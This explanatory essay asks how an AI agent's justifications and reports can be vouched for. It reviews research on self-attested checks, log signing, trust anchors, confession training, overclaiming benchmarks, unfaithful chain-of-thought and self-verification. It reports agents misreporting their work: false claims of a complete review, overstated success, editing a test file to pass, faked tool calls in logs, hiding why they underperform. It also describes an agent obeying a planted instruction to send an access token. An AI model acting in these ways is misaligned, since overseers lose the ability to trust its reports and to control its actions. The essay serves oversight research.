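# Who can vouch for an AI agent's justification when the agent writes its own evidence

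## What has to be vouched for when an agent justifies an action?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools and has some freedom to choose its steps. Companies use agents to change code, send email, approve invoices and manage computer systems. The company or person that runs an agent is its operator. The relying party is whoever has to decide whether to accept what the agent did, or its account of what it did. This may be a manager, a customer, an auditor or sometimes another program.

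The relying party receives a justification, which is the agent's statement of why an action is permitted and right, with the facts it rests on. The justification may be supported by evidence, meaning records such as test results, logs, signatures and proofs. The problem is that the agent writes much of this material itself.

### How an agent proposes, explains and reports an action

A language model produces only text, so it acts by emitting a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide to the company's Claude models, describes a cycle in which the model makes a tool call, other code runs the operation, and the result returns to the conversation. The model then either makes another call or writes a final answer. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting models to tools, calls tools "model-controlled"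 because the model picks which one to use and when. The protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse any call.

The harness is the program that relays these requests and keeps the log. It usually belongs to the operator. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) sets out a format for such logs that includes the prompts, the model's written thoughts, its replies, and every tool call with its arguments and results.

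Suppose a company rents its servers from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and an operator asks an agent to cut the bill. The agent lists the servers, checks how busy each one has been, and requests TerminateInstance, the command that permanently deletes a server, for one of them. It writes that the server "appears unused" as its reason, and afterwards reports that the server is gone and that nothing else broke. He and Yu (2026) give this example in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*. They treat "the instance appears unused" as an example of a vague claim and would replace it with a structured record called a Justification Proof.

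| Record | In the server example | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The delete command and the server's identifier | The agent |
| Reason | "Appears unused" | The agent |
| Written reasoning | The steps by which it settled on this server | The agent |
| Tool result | AWS's reply to the command | AWS, though the harness files it |
| Session log | All of the above, in order | The harness |
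| Final report | Server gone, nothing else broke | The agent |
| Cloud activity log | The deletion and the account that ordered it | AWS |

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, requires that the writer of each record be named before any claim about an agent can be checked, because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. Most deployments offer little choice of writer. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one the harness alone writes the record of a run. The last row of the table exists only because AWS happens to keep its own records.

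### Four claims inside "appears unused"

A relying party who accepts the deletion is accepting four claims: that someone authorised it, that the stated facts are true, that the agent acted for the reason it stated, and that the deletion happened as reported. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true.

Authorisation means that somebody entitled to decide permitted this deletion. Valid credentials don't prove that. Conventional access systems, as He and Yu note, admit any request from an account with sufficient permissions, and a cost-cutting agent may well have permission to delete every server the company rents. A recorded "yes" can also be insufficient. In an invented case from Zhao, a firm's agent emails a document to a press address after a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the firm's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, holds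 none that covers the email. The agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, so it establishes little more than that the interface logged a click under a user's account. Permission to delete the cloud server would have to name that server, because an instruction to clear out whatever nobody needs leaves the agent to decide what is unneeded.

Even when there is a defined test for whether a server is idle, an agent can quote every number correctly and still be wrong that the server is "unused". An AWS tool labels a server idle when its processor use peaks below 5% and its network traffic stays under 5 megabytes a day over 14 days. A server used only to run payroll on the last day of each month would meet that test on the 20th. AWS offers longer windows of 32 and 93 days, and advises customers to ask application owners about seasonal traffic and scheduled jobs that may not show up in the figures.

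In a simulation reported in *OpenKedge* (2026), an agent proposed deleting a server it had inferred was unused, although other running systems depended on it. The request was correctly formed, but a policy engine blocked it after comparing it with a live map of the company's cloud resources. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes a similar case involving a refund. The customer has logged in, the order exists and the tool call is valid, but a monitor blocks the refund because the rules require the goods to come back first and the return has not shipped.

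The agent's motive also has to be vouched for. The agent may have picked this server because it was idle, because deleting it was the quickest way to reach a savings target, or because a document it had read contained an instruction to delete it. The justification "appears unused" would read the same in all three cases, and could be true in all three. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) calls the free-form reasons that agents attach to tool calls "neither authorization nor reliable introspection", and cites earlier experiments in which models' stated reasoning left out features that had influenced their answers. The system it describes avoids the question of motive by comparing the checkable parts of an explanation (which tool, which resource, how many records, which policy rule) with server-side facts, and it never lets the agent's prose make a decision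 more permissive. This is a sensible way to guard a single action, but it doesn't help predict the next one. Once the idle machines run out, an agent trying to meet a savings target will behave differently from one looking for idle machines.

The outcome is the last thing that has to be vouched for. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj observe in *Bounded Loops* (2026) that in the most widely used frameworks, a step ends when the agent's own output reports that it has finished, and later steps begin on the basis of that report. But an agent's claim that an action succeeded cannot establish a missing effect, and *ADF-EA* (2026) builds this rule into its system for controlling devices. In the server example, AWS's reply is evidence of the deletion, but not of the agent's claim that nothing else broke. Unless somebody checked the other systems, no record supports that claim.

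### A check that its own subject can answer

An operator will want to test claims like these automatically, but such a test can go wrong in a simple way, which Bhardwaj and colleagues define. A check reads a value f(s) from its subject s and tests it against a criterion Q, so its verdict is Q(f(s)). The check is self-attested when s can set the value of f(s) even if it lacks the property the check is meant to detect.

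Some subject therefore passes the check while lacking the property. Let s* be a subject that lacks the property. Some value must satisfy Q, or the check would never pass anything. Since s* controls what f returns, let f(s*) be that value. Then Q(f(s*)) is true, and the check passes.

In the server example, the subject is the agent's deletion request, and the property is that the server it names is unused. If the operator's rule accepts any request whose "days without use" field is 14 or more, then f reads that field and Q is "at least 14". The agent fills in the field, so a request to delete the payroll server passes if the agent writes "30", even though the server is in use. Raising the threshold to 90 doesn't help, because the agent can write "90" just as easily. The agent need not be dishonest either, since it could look up the figures for the wrong server and write "30" in good faith.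 The proof establishes that a bad request can pass, but finding out how often agents actually misreport requires measurement.

The remedy is to change f. Bhardwaj and colleagues give programmers the rule "never ask the subject a question you can answer yourself". The operator's software can take the server's identifier and fetch the usage figures directly from AWS. But the agent may still control what AWS reports. AWS recommends labelling each server with its owner and its environment, such as production or testing. If the rule spares production servers and the agent has permission to edit labels, the check is again self-attested, even though the value comes from AWS. The agent could also affect the usage figures, since the server would look idle if the agent had switched off the payroll job two weeks earlier.

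Such defects are hard to see because a value that the subject supplies looks the same in the code as any other value. Bhardwaj and colleagues found three in unrelated parts of their own software. One rule required every passing verdict to come with a written reason. The code checked whether the reason was empty by calling a method on the reason object itself, so an object built for the purpose could contain no text and still pass as non-empty. The test for the rule made the same call on the same object, so it kept passing. Three cases in one system show that the defect recurs, but not how often.

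### Testimony, proof, and what a signature adds

If someone says that 8,051 is not a prime number, a listener who cannot check has to decide how far to trust the speaker. If the speaker adds that 83 times 97 makes 8,051, the listener can do the multiplication and no longer needs that trust. The statement alone is testimony, which is only as reliable as its author, while the multiplication is evidence that anyone can check, whoever wrote it. Dai and colleagues use the legal term "hearsay" for a record that only its own writer supports.

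An agent could prove some of what it would otherwise only assert. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that selected actions carry a compact cryptographic proof that they satisfy a formally stated condition, and that the receiving side check the proof before accepting the action. For the server, such a proof could establish that a given set of usage figures meets the 14-day rule, but not that the figures describe this server or that the rule matches what the company means by "unused". Somebody still has to vouch for the figures. For most facts about the world, the practical question is therefore whose testimony to accept, and AWS's metering is better evidence of a server's traffic than the word of the agent trying to delete the server. An attestation is a statement, usually signed, in which a named party vouches for a specific fact.

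Discussions of attestations often involve two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures, which both establish less than their reputation suggests. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Anyone who has the file can recompute the fingerprint, and changing one character of the file changes it. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so a later edit to an old entry breaks the links that follow. To create a digital signature, the signer computes it from the file using a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature establishes that a holder of the secret key signed exactly these contents.

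Neither tool shows whether the contents are true. If the agent holds the key, a signed "appears unused" is still the agent's testimony, though protected against alteration. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and making aider write false entries as it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, and the chain still verified in all 28.

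A log may also be incomplete, and as Zhao points out, an entry that was never written leaves every signature valid and every link intact. A party that keeps the whole chain can rebuild it undetected unless someone outside holds an earlier fingerprint. Even an intact chain "authenticates the storage and not the claim", as *Bounded Loops* puts it. In one of the three defects in that paper, the engine recorded which checker had decided each step but took the name from the checker itself, which could therefore enter a false one in the chained log.

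### Why an agent's word differs from an employee's

Organisations have always acted on the word of people whose reasoning nobody could inspect. If a human administrator had written "appears unused", most managers would have let the deletion go ahead. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) accepts that people are no more transparent than software, but argues that delegation to people comes with institutions that took centuries to build.

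The administrator is responsible by default and can answer questions, testify and face sanctions, but an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the operator has arranged for it to. Agents can also produce work faster than people can review and sign off on it. Outsiders can steer an agent by planting text in the documents it reads, which takes less effort than deceiving an employee. People signal doubt in ways their colleagues have learned to recognize, but a model writes about equally fluently whether or not it has good grounds for what it says.

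Of these differences, the ease of steering an agent seems the most damaging to a justification, because whoever plants the instruction to delete the payroll server can also plant the reason for deleting it. Questioning the agent helps less than one might hope, since however many questions it answers, every answer is more text from the same author. Dykstra lists insider threats and groupthink among the old problems of human organisations, and does not claim that people are safe delegates.

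Dykstra's remedy is to separate the evidence from the action. When one agent writes a software patch, generates the tests, summarises the results and certifies that they suffice, accountability shrinks to "a polished form of self-attestation". An operator can instead run the patch against pre-existing tests that the agent cannot edit, keep the approval rules and logging settings out of the agent's reach, and have an independently governed tool, model or human team try to refute the claim. He thinks the separation need not be perfect but should grow with the consequences of the action, and that two models sharing prompts, tools, data and incentives do not provide it.

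### Where the checking can stop

Every series of checks ends at a party or mechanism that the relying party accepts without further proof, its trust anchor. There are four candidates:

- The agent itself offers its reasons and reports.
- A verifier model, meaning a second language model, judges the agent's output or its evidence.
- The operator keeps logs and a registry, which is a maintained list of its agents with their keys, abilities or status.
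- A third-party authority, outside both agent and operator, certifies, audits or evaluates.

All of them are compared with a fact the agent does not control, ideally one signed by an attesting source. An attesting source is an independent system that holds the fact itself, such as a licence register or a test server outside the agent's reach.

Whichever anchor an operator chooses, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that the word "verified" always come with the name of the validator, the source of the evidence, how the validator is separate from the actor, and the rule for when checking stops. If the validator can't be fully independent, the assumptions it shares with the actor should be listed too. For the server, "verified unused" might become "the operator's own software fetched 93 days of usage figures from AWS with credentials the agent lacks, and the payroll team confirmed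 that it runs nothing there."

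## How accurate are agents' own accounts of what they did and why?

The agent has more information about what happened than the other three possible trust anchors. Its context (the text it works from) holds the request, the files it opened and the tool results, and no outside checker starts with all of that. Its report takes seconds to write and costs almost nothing. It may also have information that never reaches a log. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model reporting on its own answer uses the same weights and can draw on the internal activations behind that answer, including reasoning it never put into words. Barak, Wu and colleagues have not yet measured how much this helps.

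This knowledge is of little use to a relying party if the model leaves its faults out of its account, and several groups have tried to train models to report them.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a system message asks the model, after it has answered, for a second output called a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it earned by cheating and gets a further reward for admitting it.

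Barak and colleagues argue that honest confessions get more reward than lies, even though the reward model can be fooled, because honesty is easier. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that a real attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick fools the grader 50% of the time. Training then favours the trick. A lie in the confession might also succeed 50% of the time, but a model that used a trick can show exactly how it worked, and the grader only has to confirm that. As long as the grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time, they get more reward than lies.

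OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tried it on tests designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions and invented facts. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of the cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

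A further experiment trained the model to write sentences of alternately 12 and 18 words, using a grader deliberately chosen to be bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader increasingly accepted its faulty answers. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet by the end of training the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. That is reassuring about the model's candour, but less so for anyone relying on its confessions, since an agent that doesn't know it looked up usage figures for the wrong server won't confess to it. A confession that reports no violations is also much harder to check than one that admits a violation, because the checker has to go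 through every instruction. The argument that models will confess because honesty is easier than lying weakens if they become good at predicting which false statements a grader will miss.

Training a model to admit one kind of fault can make it admit other kinds too. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, 2026) describes fine-tuning models on 770 examples of admitting ordinary factual errors, then questioning them about hidden objectives planted in their instructions. Their answers identified which agents had a hidden objective with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms. Models without the training lied under the same questioning and scored 0. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) instead describes training agents to call a reporting tool as they misbehave, which made covert misbehaviour much easier to detect.

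When training rewards only correct answers, chance largely determines how often a model admits failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model (1.5 billion parameters) that already tended to admit failure and trained it on an arithmetic puzzle 20 separate times, using the same procedure. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. In another set of runs, the researchers changed only how the computer split up the calculation, which affects only rounding errors, and the admission rate still ranged from 19% to 85%. Admission rates also varied widely for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, though their success at the puzzle varied more than the small model's too. Commercial agents use far larger models, so these percentages may not apply to them. Still, an operator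 has no good reason to infer from a model's test scores that it will admit its failures.

### Claims of a complete review

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measures how commercial and open-weight agents report on long but feasible work. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, asks an agent to review a folder of files and report how it scoped the review. The five tasks are turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing infrastructure settings, and deciding whether a payments service is ready to ship. All the files fit within each model's context. The researchers broke no tools, and their prompts did not press the agent to lie or give it anything to conceal.

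Twelve models were run, eight in their makers' own command-line tools and four open-weight models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. That left 1,140 runs.

The researchers compared each final report with the record of tool calls. They leniently counted a file as touched if even one line unique to that file appeared in a tool result. A search that happened to return the line counted, and so did a read by a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts. When a run had missed files, the researchers gave a judge model the agent's report and a list of those files, and the model decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it, or claimed a complete review.

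Even under this rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs: 52.8% claimed a complete review and 27.5% did not disclose the gap. The 67.9% figure comes from tool records alone, while the 80.4% also depends on the judge model's assessment of the reports.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: gap admitted | Incomplete runs: gap left out | Incomplete runs: complete review claimed |
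|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
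| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |

Every model gave misleading reports in more than half of its incomplete runs, but in different ways. Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or claimed a complete review. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim and usually didn't mention the gap. Omissions may be harder for a relying party to handle, because a false claim can at least be compared with the log. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

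Each task contained one to four planted defects. When agents falsely claimed a complete review, they missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% they missed when they touched every file. They missed even more, 76.8%, when they admitted a gap, but that admission warned readers that the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of a finished job, and on a tedious task, claiming to have done the work takes much less effort than doing it. They did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI had found its earlier model o3 making false claims about its own actions. OpenAI reported reducing these claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that, and they misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. If OpenAI kept up the training, its effect did not carry over to long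 file reviews.

In 1,200 further runs with six of the models, requiring the agent to use subagents raised the share of complete reviews but did not fix the reporting either. When a review was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose the gap 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

These rates come from tasks chosen to be demanding. The researchers found that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have put that model at a disadvantage. The 80.4% rate is a reason for caution about long reviews, but it is weak evidence of how often an agent misreports a one-line fix.

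### Reports from everyday work

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They took one report from each session that had one and excluded those that were out of scope or impossible to settle, which left 435. One author compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than they established, but not merely because a test was absent.

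By this standard, 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The closest figure from OverclaimBench, which covers both complete and incomplete runs, is 55%. The tasks and definitions differ, so the gap between the two percentages means little, but misreporting does not look rare in either case.

To find out what the false claims look like, Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents had conceded were false after users challenged them. They sorted these into four overlapping categories, which later guided an automatic detector.

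| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's pull request tracked |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent named one audio component as the cause of silent playback, although nothing had isolated it |
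| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new fix "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health result for the previous version |

Users had to notice these errors first, so the set probably contains too few of the subtle ones. Real work often accompanied the false claim. The 225 tests did pass and the health result was real, so a manager who spot-checked either would have found it in order.

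Correcting an error took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.57 minutes). The minutes don't include time users spent reading and thinking between messages. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages during these exchanges, compared with 17.90% in a comparison sample from other sessions.

Agents that run experiments and write them up as papers make a similar mistake with numbers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which nine agents wrote 15 papers each and only 21 of the 135 passed an integrity check. They labelled 256 numbers by hand, of which 211 were reported results. Of these 211, 53 lacked proper support. Only six of those were missing from the agent's files, and the other 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run. After correcting for how they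 had drawn the sample, they estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were real values used in the wrong place.

In one paper, the agent gave 1.57 as a multiplier for the extra operations a method needed, but the files contained 1.57 only as a time in seconds. Searching the files for that number would have wrongly suggested that the claim was supported. A simple search for matching values accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. A program with no language model could trace 76% of the numbers from OpenAI's astra-6 to a suitable source, but only 8% to 17% of those from each of the seven lowest-scoring agents.

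Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents small programming tasks, checked the results against hidden tests, and found few over-claims. In 504 steps the agents claimed completion 209 times, and in only 11 of those cases did fewer than half of the hidden tests pass. All 11 came from Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, when it worked under a one-page file of rules. It had read one rule strictly and added a requirement that the task did not mention, and it truthfully reported that its own tests passed.

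The low count mostly reflects how well the agents did the work. Without the rules file, they passed 98.2% of the hidden tests, so a claim of completion was nearly always true. With the file, Codex CLI passed fewer than half of the hidden tests in 12 steps, and it claimed completion in 11 of them. Those steps come from only four small programs, too few to estimate a rate. But they are consistent with OverclaimBench on what an agent reports when the work has gone wrong, which is what matters to anyone relying on the agent's account.

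Codex CLI seems to have misread its instructions in good faith. In contrast, almost all the agents that cheated on programming tasks in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) did so knowingly, as their written reasoning shows. How much they admitted to the user varied greatly between models. One agent edited the test file it was supposed to satisfy, reasoning that "a human auditor should understand that the fix was necessary", and submitted no report.

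An agent's log can be false, but OverclaimBench and the SWE-chat study both treat it as the truth against which to measure the agent's report. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents expected a scorer to read their logs and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs contained faked tool calls.

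### Stated reasons

A log can show that an agent deleted a server, but not why. The closest thing to a record of the agent's reasons is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls such reasoning faithful to the extent that the written steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. Nobody can yet read that process directly, so researchers introduce something meant to influence the answer and check whether the model mentions it.

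In the usual test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark from the user that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches in which it does.

A model can mention a hint without admitting that the hint influenced its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) therefore instructs its judge model to distinguish three categories of reasoning: reasoning that never refers to the hint, refers to it without relying on it, or uses it as a reason. If a model notes that the user prefers C and then argues for C entirely on the merits, its reasoning falls into the second category, even if the preference determined its answer.

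*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025 whether two models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method and model family predicted them better than model size did. The rates also varied by kind of hint. When a user's suggestion had changed their answer, models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time.

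The best of these models is fairly candid in its reasoning, but people relying on its account often see only the final answer. Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers. Keyword counts are crude, and in Young's earlier work, three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, but a gap of nearly 60 points is hard to attribute to measurement error. In the server deletion case, the agent's working notes are therefore a better guide to its motive than the justification it gives.

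Because planted hints are artificial, a critic could reasonably ask whether the problem exists outside the laboratory. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* tests for it without hints, for instance by checking whether a model gives the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts thoughts into the model's own reasoning, such as that it should leave Einstein out because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name. These thoughts changed what the models produced, but the models would not acknowledge the influence.

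However, Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, reasonably argue that a chain of thought can be very useful for monitoring even when it is not strictly faithful, provided that it tends to reveal dangerous behaviour. The agents whose reasoning revealed their cheating fit that view. The argument supports checking an agent's reasoning for signs of trouble, but not accepting a stated reason as the real one just because no such signs appear.

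Confession training improves a model's account of what it did more than its account of why. Barak and colleagues asked a monitoring model to detect the influence of hints and biases, and in many cases it did worse when given the confession than when given the chain of thought. In another of their tests, the model had a motive to fail because it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After confession training, it often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay below that threshold.

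### How far an agent's word goes

The agent's word gives unequal support to the four claims behind the server deletion: authorisation, facts, motive and outcome.

An agent's admission about the outcome deserves more belief than its report of success. If the agent writes that it did not check the other systems, the relying party can check them, and loses little if the agent was wrong. OverclaimBench provides data for estimating how often a success claim is true. Suppose that all 366 runs that touched every file also claimed a complete review. Another 409 runs made that claim falsely, so it would be true 47% of the time, compared with 32% of all runs that were complete. On a long review, the agent's claim is therefore some evidence that the review was complete, but a relying party who acts on it will be wrong more often than right. "Nothing else broke" is a claim of this kind, because it covers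 many systems and takes no effort to write.

The agent's factual claims are more useful as leads. If it reports that processor use peaked at 3%, that figure probably appears in its records. Given the results on research papers, it is worth checking whether the figure is for the server and fortnight in question.

An agent can accurately describe the instruction it followed and still be wrong about who was entitled to give it. In one of Dhuri's tests, a documentation file contained a planted instruction to send an access token to a particular address. An agent sent the token, reported doing so, and remarked that the file made the step look harmless. It explained that the address belonged to the local service, "so I complied". Its account was candid but contained no evidence that anyone with authority had approved the transfer.

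An agent's account of its actions is least reliable about motive. For example, if an agent mentions a savings target in its reasoning about which server to choose, the target may well have influenced the choice. But the target may have influenced it even if the agent mentions only idle processors.

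## Can a language model check its own work?

An operator can ask an agent to check its work before reporting. This takes little effort, and there is a good reason to do it, since checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 to confirm that they are factors of 8,051 is much easier than finding those factors. If this also holds for language models, an agent could catch many of its errors before anyone relied on them.

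### The generation-verification gap

Researchers call this advantage the generation-verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, give a formula for a model that judges its own answers. In slightly simplified notation, let g be the share of its answers that are right, a the share of right answers that it accepts, and m its miss rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The gap is then

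Δ = [g·a + (1 − g)·(1 − m)] − g

The bracketed term is the share of the model's verdicts that are correct, so the formula compares accuracy at judging with accuracy at answering. For example, if a model answers correctly 70% of the time and accepts 93% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, then 80% of its verdicts are correct, which is 10 percentage points higher than its accuracy at answering.

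A large gap doesn't guarantee a useful check. A model that answers 20% of questions correctly and rejects all its answers is right in 80% of its verdicts. That is a gap of 60 points, but its verdicts don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When Davidson and colleagues measure how well models check answers proposed by users, they therefore subtract the score a checker would get by always giving the more common verdict.

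In theory, the gap should be large for puzzles and planning problems, where finding a solution takes much longer than checking one. Models can also prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it, though nobody can measure writing quality objectively.

For facts, the gap depends on how much the model has read about them. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight small open-weight models on paraphrases of them. The models could recognise a fact before they could recall it, so a gap opened early in training and usually closed later. When training moved on to unrelated material, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real data. They could neither recall nor recognise the least documented facts, could recognise but not recall better-documented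 ones, and could do both for the best documented. They could not do both for the winning lottery numbers from any year.

The researchers then trained their small models on new answers to some of the old questions. The models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the new answer and the old one when checking. If a rule has recently changed, an agent that checks it from memory may also approve either version.

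No training text covers whether a particular company's server runs payroll, so a model is no better at judging the claim that the server "appears unused" than at writing it. By rereading its context, the agent might notice that it copied a figure for the wrong server, because both figures are there. To discover the payroll job, it would have to look somewhere new.

### Early experiments with self-correction

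In 2023 several groups reported that models gave better answers after reviewing their first attempts. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced some of the largest gains to experiments that had used the correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing. In those experiments, a model could not change a right answer to a wrong one, because the review stopped once the answer was right.

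Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without this help. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. The questions included grade-school word problems and multiple-choice questions about common sense.

| Model and test | First answer correct | After two unaided reviews | With correct answers used to stop the reviews |
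|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, word problems | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, word problems | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

On the word problems, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. On the common-sense questions, the wrong options often sounded relevant, and asking the model to review its answer may have pushed it towards them. The researchers tried three wordings of the review request on two other models, and none improved the results.

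In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) chose problems whose solutions are easy to check. GPT-4 had to combine four numbers to make 24, colour the points of a graph so that no two linked points shared a colour, and plan how to rearrange blocks. It then judged each of its own solutions and used the criticism in its next attempt, for up to 15 rounds. Performance fell in almost all of these domains, largely because GPT-4 kept rejecting valid solutions.

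When an ordinary program did the checking instead, performance rose substantially. Most of that gain remained even when the researchers removed the criticism and repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer. The gain therefore came mostly from having a correct verdict, which GPT-4 could not reliably supply even for graph colouring, where a short loop of code can. Stechly and colleagues argue that the analogy with computational complexity may not apply to language models at all. If a model answers mostly by retrieving something similar to what it has read, it may struggle to check answers that a program can check easily.

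### Training models to check themselves

Both sets of experiments used models that are now long out of date, and developers have since begun to train models specifically for checking. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) took small Qwen2.5 models and trained one copy of each to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right. Training the models to solve problems did not improve their self-checking to the same degree, but training them to check also made them better at solving. On average across six benchmarks, the copies trained to check solved problems about as well as the copies trained to solve, and the largest used only about a quarter as much text.

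The copies trained to check also became more accurate at judging another model's solutions. Accuracy rose from 46% to 62% for the smallest copy and from 64% to 70% for the largest. This shows that training can improve checking, but even the largest copy was still wrong in 30% of cases, so its judgments also need to be checked.

*DeepSeekMath-V2*, a system from late 2025, applies self-checking to written proofs, which have no short final answer to compare with a key. One model is trained to grade proofs against a rubric, and another checks the grading. The grades are used to train a prover that criticises and repairs its own proofs. The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is evidence that self-checking helps models solve hard problems.

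Models still produce right answers more often than they can identify them. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had GPT-5.4-mini attempt 86 competition problems eight times each. At least one attempt was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a right one on only 41.9%. Jain reports that the model recovered 36% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, which implies that a single attempt was right about 35% of the time. Self-checking therefore gained about 7 of a possible 20 percentage points. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its possible improvement. Jain also concludes that the shortfall grows as models become better at solving problems, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for that.

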